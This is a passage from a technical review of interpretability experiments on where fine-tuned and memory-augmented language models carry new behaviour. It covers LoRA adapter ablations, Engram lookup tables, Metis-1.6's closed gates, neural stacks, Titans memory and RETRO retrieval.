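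Size was a better guide within the adapters. A rank-16 adapter is a sum of 16 rank-one pieces, and Suri and colleagues ranked the pieces by norm and tested them on 500 videos. They scored captions by word overlap with a reference, which was 0.056 without the adapter and 0.126 with all of it. The largest piece alone raised the score to 0.089, nearly half of the full gain, while the smallest alone didn't raise it. Yet the other 15 pieces without the largest scored 0.132, slightly above the full adapter, though the confidence intervals overlapped. So the largest piece could do part of the job alone, but the adapter didn't need it. The same piece was the largest for all 500 videos, and they suggest that it may carry a general habit of captioning. Swapping that piece between two videos would test the idea, since a general habit should persist after the swap.

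### Attention adapters and MLP adapters

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, taught a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length by training adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, on every attention and MLP matrix. They trained on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The adapters achieved 73–90% of the improvement from retraining all the model's weights. The researchers then removed either all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters and tested the model on competition problems (AIME 2024), a broader set of maths problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

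| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no adapters | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| All adapters | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Attention adapters removed | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP adapters removed | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |

Without the attention adapters, the model still beat the original on all three tests. Without the MLP adapters, it fell below the original on AIME and stayed only slightly above it on the other two. This suggests that the MLP adapters carry most of the new ability.

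On AIME, the model that kept only the attention adapters solved 4 of the 30 problems, while the original model solved 7. If the attention adapters merely contributed little, the two scores should be about the same. A lower score would mean that they do harm without the MLP adapters, an effect of combining parts that weren't trained together, but with so few problems the difference could easily be chance. The combined losses are stronger evidence. Removing the attention adapters lowered the AIME score by 13.3 points and removing the MLP adapters lowered it by 36.7, a total of 50, although both sets together had added only 26.7. On MATH-500 the two losses add up to exactly the gain. At least on the harder problems, then, the two sets seem to depend on each other, and the ablation can't separate what the MLP adapters had learned from the damage done by splitting the pair.

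A retrained ablation avoids the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with adapters on either all the attention matrices or all the MLP matrices. Both versions raised the MATH-500 score from 43.2 to 47.4. On a coding test, the score rose from 52.4 to 59.8 with attention adapters and to 57.9 with MLP adapters. The two versions' averages over seven tests, 60.2 and 60.1, were barely above the untuned model's 60.0, because both scored lower on other tests, mainly on truthfulness. The model and training data differ from those of Ward and colleagues, so these scores don't overturn their result. But they do suggest that attention adapters can learn such skills when trained alone, even if the MLP adapters account for most of the improvement when both are trained together.

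Which added weights seem to carry the new behaviour also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tested an adapter for an agent that does household tasks in a text game while following a rule. With the full adapter, the agent won 90% of 60 games and followed the rule in 90%. With only the MLP updates, both figures were 92%. With only the attention updates, the agent still won 77% but followed the rule in just 7%. A researcher who measured only wins would have thought the attention updates nearly adequate.

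### Removing weights in order and at random

Deleting many weights at once can damage a model whatever those weights carry, so researchers need a control that deletes the same number at random. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, ran this comparison on adapters for maths problems. Before training, they scored every entry of $B$ by its average squared gradient over a sample of problems, which measures how strongly the loss responds to that entry. They then zeroed these entries in fully trained adapters, either in order of score or at random.

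Deleting entries in order of score reduced accuracy faster than deleting them at random in all four combinations of model and dataset. The largest loss was 12.2 points, for an adapter that had added 21.6. Another adapter had added 9.8 points and lost 5.0. Deleting the high-scoring entries therefore removed about half the benefit of these two adapters. The number of deletions alone can't explain the damage, since random deletions of the same size did less harm, but the high-scoring entries may still be the ones whose removal most disrupts the remaining weights.

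In *RSRA*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for whole adapter modules on a yes-or-no question task. They ranked the modules by how far removing each one shifted the model's hidden states. Removing the top quarter raised the loss by more than 0.20, compared with 0.07 for a random quarter and 0.03 for the bottom quarter.

Sehanobish and Lovering also trained only the chosen entries from the start, which removes the worry about broken combinations. How much the choice of entries mattered depended on the kind of training. With reinforcement learning on school maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model began at 9.5% accuracy. Training 10,000 high-scoring entries raised its accuracy to 63.2%, about the same as the full adapter's 62.8%, while training 10,000 random entries raised it only to 9.8%. With supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, 50,000 random entries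 did almost as well as 50,000 chosen ones (61.6% and 62.1%, from a start of 53.0%).

Sehanobish and Lovering's explanation is that supervised gradients point in much the same direction from step to step, so nearly any set of entries accumulates a useful change. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between steps was 0.76 for supervised training and 0.04 for reinforcement learning. When the directions are almost unrelated, most entries wander and only a few are pushed consistently in one direction. The random entries had moved by a similar overall amount, yet the model's predictions hardly changed, so the distance an adapter's weights have moved is not a reliable sign that the adapter has much effect.

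### Where an adapter sits and where its effect travels

All these tests change the adapter's weights. A researcher can instead leave the adapter in place and follow its effect through the rest of the network. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, using a 24-layer model with adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. They intervened on the output of one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how much the probability of the adapted model's top token changed. MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change, although none contained an adapter.

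This is possible because the adapters change what attention adds to the residual stream, which the MLPs then take as input. Someone who patched an MLP and saw the new behaviour disappear could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had altered that MLP. When Zuo and colleagues removed the adapters from one kind of attention matrix at a time, those on the value matrices accounted for about 46% of the effect within attention, and those on the query and key matrices for about 27% each.

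However, most of the 58.4% share reflects how the original model works, because MLP blocks already accounted for 56–60% of the measured effect in the same model without adapters. In a stricter experiment, Zuo and colleagues ran the model with its adapters switched off, saved each block's output, and inserted the saved outputs one at a time into the adapted run to isolate the change that the adapters caused in each block. The MLP share was 62–64% on the three datasets tested, 4 to 6 points above the share without adapters. These results are good evidence that the adapters' effect travels through MLPs, but only modest evidence that it depends on them more than the model's ordinary processing does.

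### How few adapters are enough

Researchers were removing adapters before LoRA existed. In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) worked with an older kind, small extra networks placed inside the transformer's layers. To speed up models that handle several tasks at once, they dropped the adapters from the lower layers and reported a minimal decrease in performance. They did this during training as well as in use, so the remaining adapters could learn to work without the dropped ones.

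Zhang and colleagues went much further, with a method called DomLoRA that trains a single adapter. To place it, they used the formula for $\nabla_B$ above to estimate the size of the first gradient of $B$ at every matrix in the model. In each model, one MLP down-projection stood out across all four training datasets. It was in layer 1 of the Llama model and layer 6 of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

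On general instruction data, the Llama model averaged 61.8 with the single adapter and 58.2 with adapters everywhere, although the single adapter had only 0.7% as many trainable parameters. But the untuned model scored 61.0, so ordinary LoRA had made it worse, and much of the single adapter's lead came from avoiding that loss. Tasks where ordinary LoRA helped give a fairer comparison. It raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 43.2 to 48.4 and on a coding test from 56.7 to 65.9. The single adapter reached 48.2 and 65.9, so one adapter was enough on these tasks. This does not show that the other 223 adapters in an ordinary LoRA model do nothing, because Zhang and colleagues compared separately trained models, and a model trained with all the adapters may spread the new behaviour across many of them.

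One adapter, or a few, is not always enough either, and the parts that carry a behaviour in one trained model are not necessarily the best places to teach it to another. Zuo and colleagues trained adapters on 12 of a model's 36 layers, which they chose by ablating the original model. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.3 on Chinese instructions, better than the 16.4 for 12 random layers but far worse than the 5.8 for all 36. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) used patching in a fully fine-tuned model to choose which blocks of a small model to adapt. On school maths problems, adapting every block gave a lower test loss than adapting only the chosen ones.

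### Decisions and reports about decisions

Adapters also let researchers test whether two behaviours depend on the same added weights. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) applied this test to a model's descriptions of its own choices. They invented 100 characters, each with hidden preferences about some product, such as caring a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. They trained a LoRA adapter on a 32-billion-parameter model to choose between two products as each character would. In a separate conversation, they then asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, which it had never been trained to report.

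The model's choices became accurate well before its reports did. After 1,000 training steps, the preferences inferred from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but at only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues then removed the adapter's layers in sequence from either end. The 3,000-step version lost its preferences 5 or 6 layers earlier in the network than the 1,000-step version, which suggests that the information had moved to where the model's existing machinery for putting information into words could use it.

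A retrained ablation on a 40-layer model supports this. Training adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate than training them in every layer. Training only later layers never had this benefit, so the smaller number of trainable weights was not the reason.

For the direct comparison, they trained small extra adapters for new characters, one on top of the early version and one on the late version, and kept 32 pairs that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported on their choices. They scored every part of each extra adapter with attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching that scales the adapter up from zero in small steps and uses gradients to divide the resulting change in output among the parts. The scores for making a decision and for reporting on it had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models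 with accurate reports and 0.08 in those with inaccurate reports.

Because these scores are approximate, Atkinson and colleagues checked them by intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the full adapter's effect this restored on the other task. They used the same kind of KL ratio as for the indirect effect. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share of that effect.

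In every pair, though, the accurate adapter belonged to the version with more training, and longer training might raise the similarity by itself. Comparing the 100 original characters within the early version avoids this problem, and there the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.38). The two groups' scores also overlapped, so a low similarity in a single model is weak evidence that its reports are wrong.

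## Memory modules that models use and memory modules they switch off

Designers usually train a memory module together with the rest of the network, whereas they add an adapter to a model that already works. The network can therefore learn either to depend on the memory module or to do without it. Both happened in 2026 with one design, Engram. Deleting Engram's tables from language models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek removes most of the models' recall of facts. In Metis-1.6, a pair of models that Vollmer built alone, training shut the tables off, and deleting them changed almost nothing.

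### How Engram looks up a phrase

Much ordinary text consists of names and set phrases, which a model can look up instead of working out. Suppose a model has just read "Alexander the Great". Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. It then takes the last two tokens, "the great", and the last three, "alexander the great". These short runs of tokens are called n-grams.

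No table could hold a row for every possible n-gram, so Engram picks the row with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking row number. Unrelated n-grams sometimes get the same row, which is called a collision. Engram keeps eight tables for each length of n-gram, each with its own formula, because two n-grams that collide in one table will probably not collide in the others. The tables for the two lengths give 16 short vectors, which Engram joins end to end into one long vector $e_t$ for position $t$.

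The choice of rows depends only on the last few tokens, so their content may not suit the context. A gate deals with this. Two learned matrices turn $e_t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the gate compares the key with the hidden state $h_t$, which reflects the whole text so far:

$$k_t = W_K e_t, \qquad v_t = W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

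Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and $d$ is the number of entries in $h_t$. If $d$ is 2,560 and we ignore some learned rescaling, a cosine similarity of 0 between the state and the key gives a gate of 0.5, a similarity of 0.05 gives 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07. The module adds $\alpha_t v_t$ to the residual stream, along with a small correction computed from neighbouring tokens.

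### Facts in DeepSeek's tables

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* tested a model with Engram against a matched control. Both were mixtures of experts, whose layers hold many small MLPs (the experts) and use only a few for each token. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. To make room for Engram's table of 5.7 billion parameters, the researchers cut the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55.

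| Test | Control | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| C3 (reading comprehension) | 60.1 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The researchers also set the table's output to zero in the trained model. The model then kept only 29–44% of its original score on factual tests, with the lowest share on TriviaQA, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, with the highest on C3.

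Training with a table improved scores on C3 more than on TriviaQA, but deleting the table from the finished model lowered the TriviaQA score by about 36 points and the C3 score by only 4 or 5. This is probably because a model with a table stores many of its facts there, while a model without one stores nearly as many in its extra experts. The table is necessary for this trained model's factual recall, but a model of the same size can learn most of those facts without it.

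The larger gains in reasoning need another explanation. The paper proposes that look-ups save the early layers from having to assemble names and phrases, which leaves more layers for harder work. In support, it reports that hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model are most similar to those at about layer 12 of the control. This comparison only measures similarity and doesn't test the explanation by intervening on the model.

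As with any zero ablation, some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value. The paper acknowledges this and therefore discusses only the most and least affected kinds of test. General damage should have lowered scores on both, so the good results on reading comprehension are some evidence against it. Part of the contrast may still come from the tests' formats, because a damaged model can score some points on C3 by guessing among the options, while TriviaQA requires it to produce the answer.

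Newer models provide similar evidence. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two models with tables of this type, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Zeroing the tables lowered the DeepSeek model's PopQA score from 52.4 to 15.6 and the Qwen model's from 39.6 to 26.7. The DeepSeek model's answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

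Chen and colleagues also came closer to testing whether the content of the tables matters. To compress the tables, they stored each number in the rows with roughly one bit of precision. PopQA accuracy did not fall when they used these coarse rows only to compute the gates, but it fell by 4.0 points when they used them only for the values. When they used coarse rows for both, accuracy fell by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and 1.5 points on the most popular quarter. Asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the model with full-precision rows correctly answered Anthony Burgess, while the model with coarse rows answered "Ellen Gilchrist".

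The model therefore depends on what the rows contain, unlike the image generator that Wang and colleagues studied, where the choice of row hardly mattered. It would be even stronger evidence if the model, given the rows for another novel's title while reading this question, named that novel's author.

The gates in the DeepSeek model were often small. In the question about *The Pianoplayers*, one gate was 0.035 on the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of the rare title. So a low average gate is weak evidence that a model doesn't use its table, because the gate may open on exactly the tokens where the table is useful.

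### The closed gates of Metis-1.6

Vollmer trained two models, Logos and Praxis. Logos has 10.2 billion parameters plus 1.77 billion in memory tables, and Praxis has 2.9 billion plus 0.60 billion. As in Engram, each model hashes two- and three-token phrases to select 16 vectors, joins them, and adds the result to the residual stream through a gate.

The average gate values were far smaller than those in the DeepSeek example. After pretraining, they were between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every point where the memory entered, and after fine-tuning none exceeded 0.0141. A tiny gate could still matter if it multiplied a very large vector, so Vollmer also measured the size of what the table added, which was always below 0.85% of the size of the stream it was added to.

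Deleting the memory tables confirmed that they contributed little. The table below gives the models' prediction loss, where lower is better. The first two rows are in bits per byte of text, and the last two are in nats per token, a similar unit based on natural logarithms.

| Model and text | With the table | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Logos, pretraining prose | 0.733898 | 0.733894 |
| Praxis, pretraining prose | 0.78110 | 0.78123 |
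| Logos, fine-tuning text | 1.184412 | 1.183764 |
| Praxis, fine-tuning text | 1.281273 | 1.279714 |

In three of the four comparisons, the model did very slightly better without its table. Vollmer released both models without the tables, which cut the Logos file from 24.35 to 20.80 gigabytes.

This is strong evidence that the tables were nearly useless for ordinary prediction, but it doesn't quite show that they had no effect. On the fine-tuning text, deleting the table changed Logos's most probable next token about once in every 43 tokens. Many of these changes may have been between tokens that were almost equally probable, and the loss shows that they did no harm on average. Average loss is also a crude measure of how well a model recalls rare facts. Chen and colleagues estimated that, on PopQA questions, 1% of the look-ups in one of the DeepSeek model's two memory layers accounted for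 54% of that layer's importance. Running PopQA on Logos with and without its table would directly test whether the table held any obscure facts.

### Why the results differ

Several things changed at once between the two projects.

| | DeepSeek's test model | Metis-1.6 Logos |
|---|---|---|
| Table parameters | 5.7 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Rows in each hash table | about 2.3 million | about 1.7 million |
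| Pretraining text | 262 billion tokens | 805 billion tokens |
| Layers before the first look-up | attention | Mamba-2 |
| Where the memory enters | layers 2 and 15 | layers 2 and 5, on each of two passes |
| Gate takes account of the retrieved row | yes | no |
| Learning rate for the table | 5 times the base rate | 2 times the base rate |

One of Vollmer's two explanations is hash collisions. With 1.7 million rows per table and 805 billion tokens of text, common and rare phrases must often share a row, so the retrieved vector is noisy. If the noise hurts the model more than the information helps it, training steadily closes the gate.

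But a small table can't be the whole reason. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek's researchers added a table of 1.6 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the one in Logos, to a 3-billion-parameter model. After 100 billion tokens, the model's loss was 1.768, compared with 1.808 without the table. Logos read eight times as much text, which would have made more distinct phrases collide, so collisions remain a possible explanation. Chen and colleagues also describe a study called Engram-Nine, which gave the most frequent phrases their own rows and found no improvement in loss at an equal number of parameters. But that model was small and trained on only 82 million tokens, so its results may be weak evidence about a run ten thousand times longer.

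Vollmer's other explanation is that the table is redundant. Logos consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers, which are recurrent and carry a running summary from one token to the next. Each layer includes a short convolution that blends the vectors of four neighbouring tokens. Two of these layers come before the first look-up, so the model may already have encoded the local phrase before the table supplies it. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next relies on its table even though it uses Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent layer that normally includes short convolutions. This is evidence that redundancy is not a sufficient explanation, though the two models differ in many other ways.

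The gates themselves suggest a third possibility, which Vollmer does not list. The gate in Metis is

$$g_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h_t^{\top} u}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right),$$

where $u$ is a learned vector and $b$ a learned number, both fixed after training. The retrieved row does not appear in the formula. Engram's gate can admit a useful row and reject a corrupted one in the same context, but this gate must treat them alike. It also has a simple way to shut everything out. If $b$ falls to −7 and the first term is near zero, the gate is 0.0009 whatever the table contains. DeepSeek's researchers found that removing their context-dependent gate was one of the three changes that harmed the loss most, which makes the gate a reasonable suspect.

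A fourth possibility is a fault in the training program. Vollmer found that the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes) specified in the settings had never run. A different one had trained the model, except for the attention layers, which a third had trained by mistake. Vollmer therefore treats every conclusion about the architecture as conditional on this error. A nearly closed gate also holds back training, so a module that started badly might never have recovered.

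No one has tested these explanations directly. The deletions were done on finished models, so they also don't show whether the table helped early in training, as the removable components described earlier did. The test that takes the least compute would be to train small copies of Metis, each with one change: Engram's gate, more rows, no early convolutions, or the intended optimizer. Vollmer plans a table of 50 billion parameters for the next version. If its gates stay open, collisions will look like a better explanation, but that version's new architecture and optimizer could also be the reason.

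### Stacks and controllers

Well before Engram, researchers had seen models leave their memory modules unused. In 2018 the usual network for text was the LSTM, which reads one item at a time and carries forward a state vector that serves as its own small memory. Some designers added a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. At each step, a network called the controller determines what to add (push) and how much to remove (pop).

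In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) trained these networks to reverse strings of 0s and 1s. A stack suits this task because pushing every symbol and then popping them all gives the string backwards. They trained on strings with an average length of 10, tested on strings about twice as long, and repeated each experiment ten times. An LSTM with a stack reached a median accuracy of 71.0%, and an LSTM without one reached 68.6%. A much simpler controller with no memory except the stack reached 100%.

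The LSTM controller pushed and popped at a uniform rate whatever it was reading, while the simple controller learned the intended procedure. The stack could therefore do the job, but the LSTM's own state kept it from learning that procedure during training. Hao and colleagues suggest that too few training examples require full use of a stack for gradual optimization to lead to it.

However, removing the alternative memory did not guarantee proper use of the stack. On a task that required predicting closing brackets, the simple controller scored 80.3% with a stack and 60.5% without one, but it never popped anything. It used the top of the stack as scratch space instead.

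Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, tried to design networks that could not bypass their memory. They used the Neural Turing Machine, a network whose controller writes vectors to numbered memory slots and reads them back, and a more elaborate successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer. Normally the output depends on both the vector read from memory, $r_t$, and the controller's state, $h_t$. Because $h_t$ carries information from earlier steps, the network can answer without using the slots.

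They split the controller's calculation in two. For their simpler controller it becomes

$$h'_t = \varphi(W_x x_t + W_r r_{t-1} + b), \qquad h_t = \varphi(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + W_r r_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and $\varphi$ a fixed function. The full state $h_t$ still decides where to read and write, but the output now depends on $h'_t$ and $r_t$. Since $h'_t$ leaves out the previous state $h_{t-1}$, the controller's own memory no longer has a direct path to the answer. The change adds no parameters.

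On a sequence-copying task, the Neural Turing Machine with a standard LSTM controller got 11.0% of bits wrong on average and solved the task in 3 of 10 training runs. With the new controller, the average error was 0.0% and all 10 runs solved the task. In the failed runs, the network often produced partly correct output while reading from memory slots where it had not written the sequence. On six simple question-answering tasks, the same change lowered the average error of the Differentiable Neural Computer from 15.0% to 3.2%.

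The remedy sometimes failed. When the task was to reverse a sequence, the new version of the simpler controller raised the Neural Turing Machine's error from 2.0% to 15.2% and reduced the number of successful runs from 8 to 2. Taguchi and Tsuruoka found that an unsuccessful network wrote to many slots at once but read from only one. They concluded that it still kept the sequence in the controller's state and used the slots only to pass it to the output. Deleting the memory would have broken this network, but only because the sequence passed through the memory on its way from the controller to the output.

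### Titans and the only route between segments

Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, replaces slots and tables with a small neural network whose weights change as the model reads. It is meant to hold what attention can no longer reach in a long text. The text arrives in chunks. After each chunk $c$, the memory network $\mathcal{M}$ takes a gradient step to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \lVert \mathcal{M}(K_c) - V_c \rVert^2,$$

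where $K_c$ and $V_c$ hold the keys and values that attention computes for the chunk. In effect it learns to produce each value when given its key. To read from the memory later, the model feeds it a query and takes the output.

The Google team released no code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own version and removed its parts in turn. In recommending the next film, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, close to the 0.45 of an established model that did not split its input into chunks. In filling in missing words in news articles, the full model had an F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, of 0.0431, compared with 0.0399 without the memory. All the word-prediction scores were very low, so that comparison by itself is weak evidence that the memory helps.

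Di Nepi and colleagues then tested whether the memory could learn anything new after training by freezing the rest of the model and updating only the memory. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further updates slowly lowered it. The module therefore helps when it trains with the rest of the model, but some of that benefit may come from its trained weights rather than from anything it stores while reading. Zahn and Chana (2026), who propose a rival kind of memory in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, also report that Titans stored facts but failed to retrieve them on demand.

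Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, fitted such memories to a finished model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose own weights they kept frozen. Behrouz was one of the designers of Titans. Their method starts from an exact identity. Attention's output is a weighted average, so one can split it into a part from earlier segments and a part from the current one:

$$O = \lambda\, O_{\text{hist}} + (1-\lambda)\, O_{\text{local}},$$

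where $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to earlier segments. Titan-Llama computes $O_{\text{local}}$ as usual, replaces $O_{\text{hist}}$ with the memory's output, and learns to predict $\lambda$.

In the main version, only the first four layers work this way. With their attention confined to segments and no memory added, the model scored 23.9% on QuALITY, a test of questions about long stories and articles, and 14.5% on LongHealth, which uses long patient records. With memory, it scored 40.5% and 40.8%. But the later layers could still attend to the entire text, so the memory may only have repaired the early layers' output enough for the later layers to retrieve the needed facts from the text, without carrying those facts itself.

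Pan and Behrouz therefore ran another version in which the later layers also had access to only the current segment, so information could pass from one segment to the next only through the memory.

| All layers limited to local segments | QuALITY | LongHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 26.8% | 15.8% |
| With memory | 35.2% | 32.3% |
| Original model with full attention | 43.3% | 54.3% |

The memory recovered about half of the lost accuracy on QuALITY and just over 40% on LongHealth. Retrieval across segments remained unreliable on RULER, a set of tests that includes finding items hidden in long texts. With full attention in the later layers, the model had found a single hidden item 97.3% of the time in texts of about 4,000 tokens. That success evidently depended on the later layers, even if the memory helped them.

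Blocking the bypass guarantees that any information from an earlier segment reached the answer through the memory, but a higher score may not reflect such information. The added weights had extra training on long documents and finally on QuALITY's own training questions, to adapt the model to multiple choice. QuALITY questions have four options, so the 26.8% score without memory is about what guessing would achieve. LongHealth questions have five, so 15.8% is below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

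To separate the effect of the memory's contents from that of the trained weights, a researcher could keep the weights, fill the memory with a different patient's records, and ask the original question. If the score stayed near 32%, the contents would have contributed little. If it fell and the answers began to match the other patient, the memory would be carrying facts between segments. This result would apply only to the model with restricted attention, because with full attention restored, the later layers could read the records directly.

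## Retrieval: copied words and citations to unused documents

Retrieval gives a model ordinary text, unlike a learned lookup table, whose vectors mean nothing outside the network that trained with them. A search program finds passages related to the input, and the model reads them as it writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They claim that the model combines the retrieved knowledge with its own and, for systems that add citations, that a citation shows which document an answer came from. Either claim can be false while the other is true. A model might learn a fact from one passage and cite another, or it might cite the right passage for words it only copied.

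### RETRO and the case for generalisation

The first claim had its best-known early test in RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) presented in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. RETRO cuts text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, a separate frozen network turns the chunk into a vector, and a search finds the chunks in a large database whose vectors lie closest. Each of these neighbours comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its own document, since a text that resembles the last chunk may continue in a similar way. A small encoder reads the neighbours, and extra attention layers let the main model draw on them while it predicts the next chunk. If the next token $x_{t+1}$ belongs to chunk $C_u$, its probability is

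$$P\big(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t},\ \mathrm{Ret}(C_1), \dots, \mathrm{Ret}(C_{u-1})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Ret}(C)$ stands for the neighbours of chunk $C$ and their continuations.

RETRO, a model with 7.5 billion parameters and a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, predicted text better than models of 178 and 280 billion parameters on most test sets in a standard collection. But a database that large may contain the test text. Given the opening of *Hamlet*, RETRO continued with Shakespeare's lines, which were also in the passages it retrieved. Replacing a database of Wikipedia text with the full one cut perplexity on a test set of Wikipedia articles from 18.97 to 3.92, partly because the larger database held near-copies of the articles.

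Borgeaud and colleagues measured the longest run of tokens that each test chunk shared with its closest matches in the training data. RETRO still beat an ordinary transformer on chunks that shared fewer than eight tokens in a row, and they concluded that it could generalise from its parameters and its database together. RETRO also beat the ordinary transformer at predicting Wikipedia text newer than the database. After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it answered 45.5% correctly, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieved passages.

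However, limiting the longest run allows a lot of copying. A 64-token chunk can pass the filter with eight separate runs of seven copied tokens, 56 in all.

### Sorting the gain by overlap

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, looked at single tokens instead of whole chunks. They built their own RETRO and gave each test token a number $n$, the length of the longest run that ends at that token and also appears in a neighbour. Suppose a neighbour contains "its lodge from mud and sticks" and the test text reads "a lodge from mud keeps wolves out". Then "lodge" has an $n$ of 1, "from" of 2 and "mud" of 3, while "keeps" has an $n$ of 0. For each token they compared the loss with retrieval off and on:

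$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{off}} - \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{on}}.$$

Retrieval lowered the total loss by 11%, with reductions ranging from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on computer code. Almost all of this gain came from tokens that also appeared in a retrieved neighbour. Among tokens with no overlap, retrieval helped some and hurt others, and was slightly harmful overall. Once five tokens in a row matched, the loss was 6% of its value for tokens without overlap, which suggests that the model had switched to copying.

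The experiment was much smaller than the original, with a model of about 425 million parameters and a database of 52 billion tokens. The comparison was also a fixed-checkpoint ablation, meaning that the "off" model was the same trained network without its retrieval layers. Its other layers had learned alongside retrieval and might have come to depend on it. Norlund and colleagues lacked the resources to train a separate model without retrieval, but they point out that in the original study, RETRO with retrieval off did about as well as an ordinary transformer.

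Overlap is also weak evidence of copying when $n$ is 1. If a neighbour mentions "the capital, Kampala" and the test text reads "Uganda is governed from Kampala", "Kampala" counts as overlapping, although the model would have to connect the two statements to benefit. Copying is the natural explanation for gains on long runs, but gains on isolated words may partly come from combining information in the way Borgeaud and colleagues had in mind.

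### Learning to use retrieved text

In a follow-up, *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) kept a trained RETRO model fixed and replaced its search by meaning with BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. Perplexity fell from 14.00 without retrieval to 10.87 with the original search and 8.95 with BM25. The model therefore benefited more from shared wording than from the similarity in meaning its designers had chosen, although passages that share more words may also be more relevant.

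Overlap between the training text and the retrieved text also affects whether a model learns to use retrieval. In *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025) added RETRO's retrieval layers to a 345-million-parameter model and trained ten copies, each with a different cap on how many tokens a neighbour could share with the chunk used for the search. They tested every copy with the same uncapped search. Copies limited to fewer than 32 shared tokens gained almost nothing from retrieval, while those with looser caps learned to use it. Scores on Natural Questions followed the same pattern. This is another case where training left a component unused, because neighbours with little overlap did too little to lower the loss. The strictest caps also left more neighbour slots empty, so those copies had less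 retrieved text to learn from. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the retrieved text with paraphrases of the current chunk, the copy capped at 32 eventually learned to use retrieval too.

These results describe what RETRO learned from its particular training, and RETRO is now mainly of historical interest. The later systems described below put retrieved passages into the model's ordinary input. With suitable training, a model can do more with such text than copy it. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented facts such as "dax are fiercer than fep", but withheld the reverse of some facts, such as "fep are meeker than dax". An ordinary transformer learned the forward facts but scored close to zero on the withheld reversals. A model that trained and ran with the relevant document in its input did well on them. It could not have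 completed "fep are meeker than" with "dax" by copying what follows "fep" in the document, because "dax" comes before "fep" there. Norlund and colleagues' method would still count "dax" as an overlapping token with an $n$ of 1.

The benefit came from the content of the documents. It disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested a model with irrelevant documents, so longer or more varied input cannot explain it. The model also needed some training examples that stated a fact and its reverse together. Without them, it got only about 12% of the withheld reversals right, even with the relevant document present. The search in this experiment always supplied the needed document, but real searches often don't.

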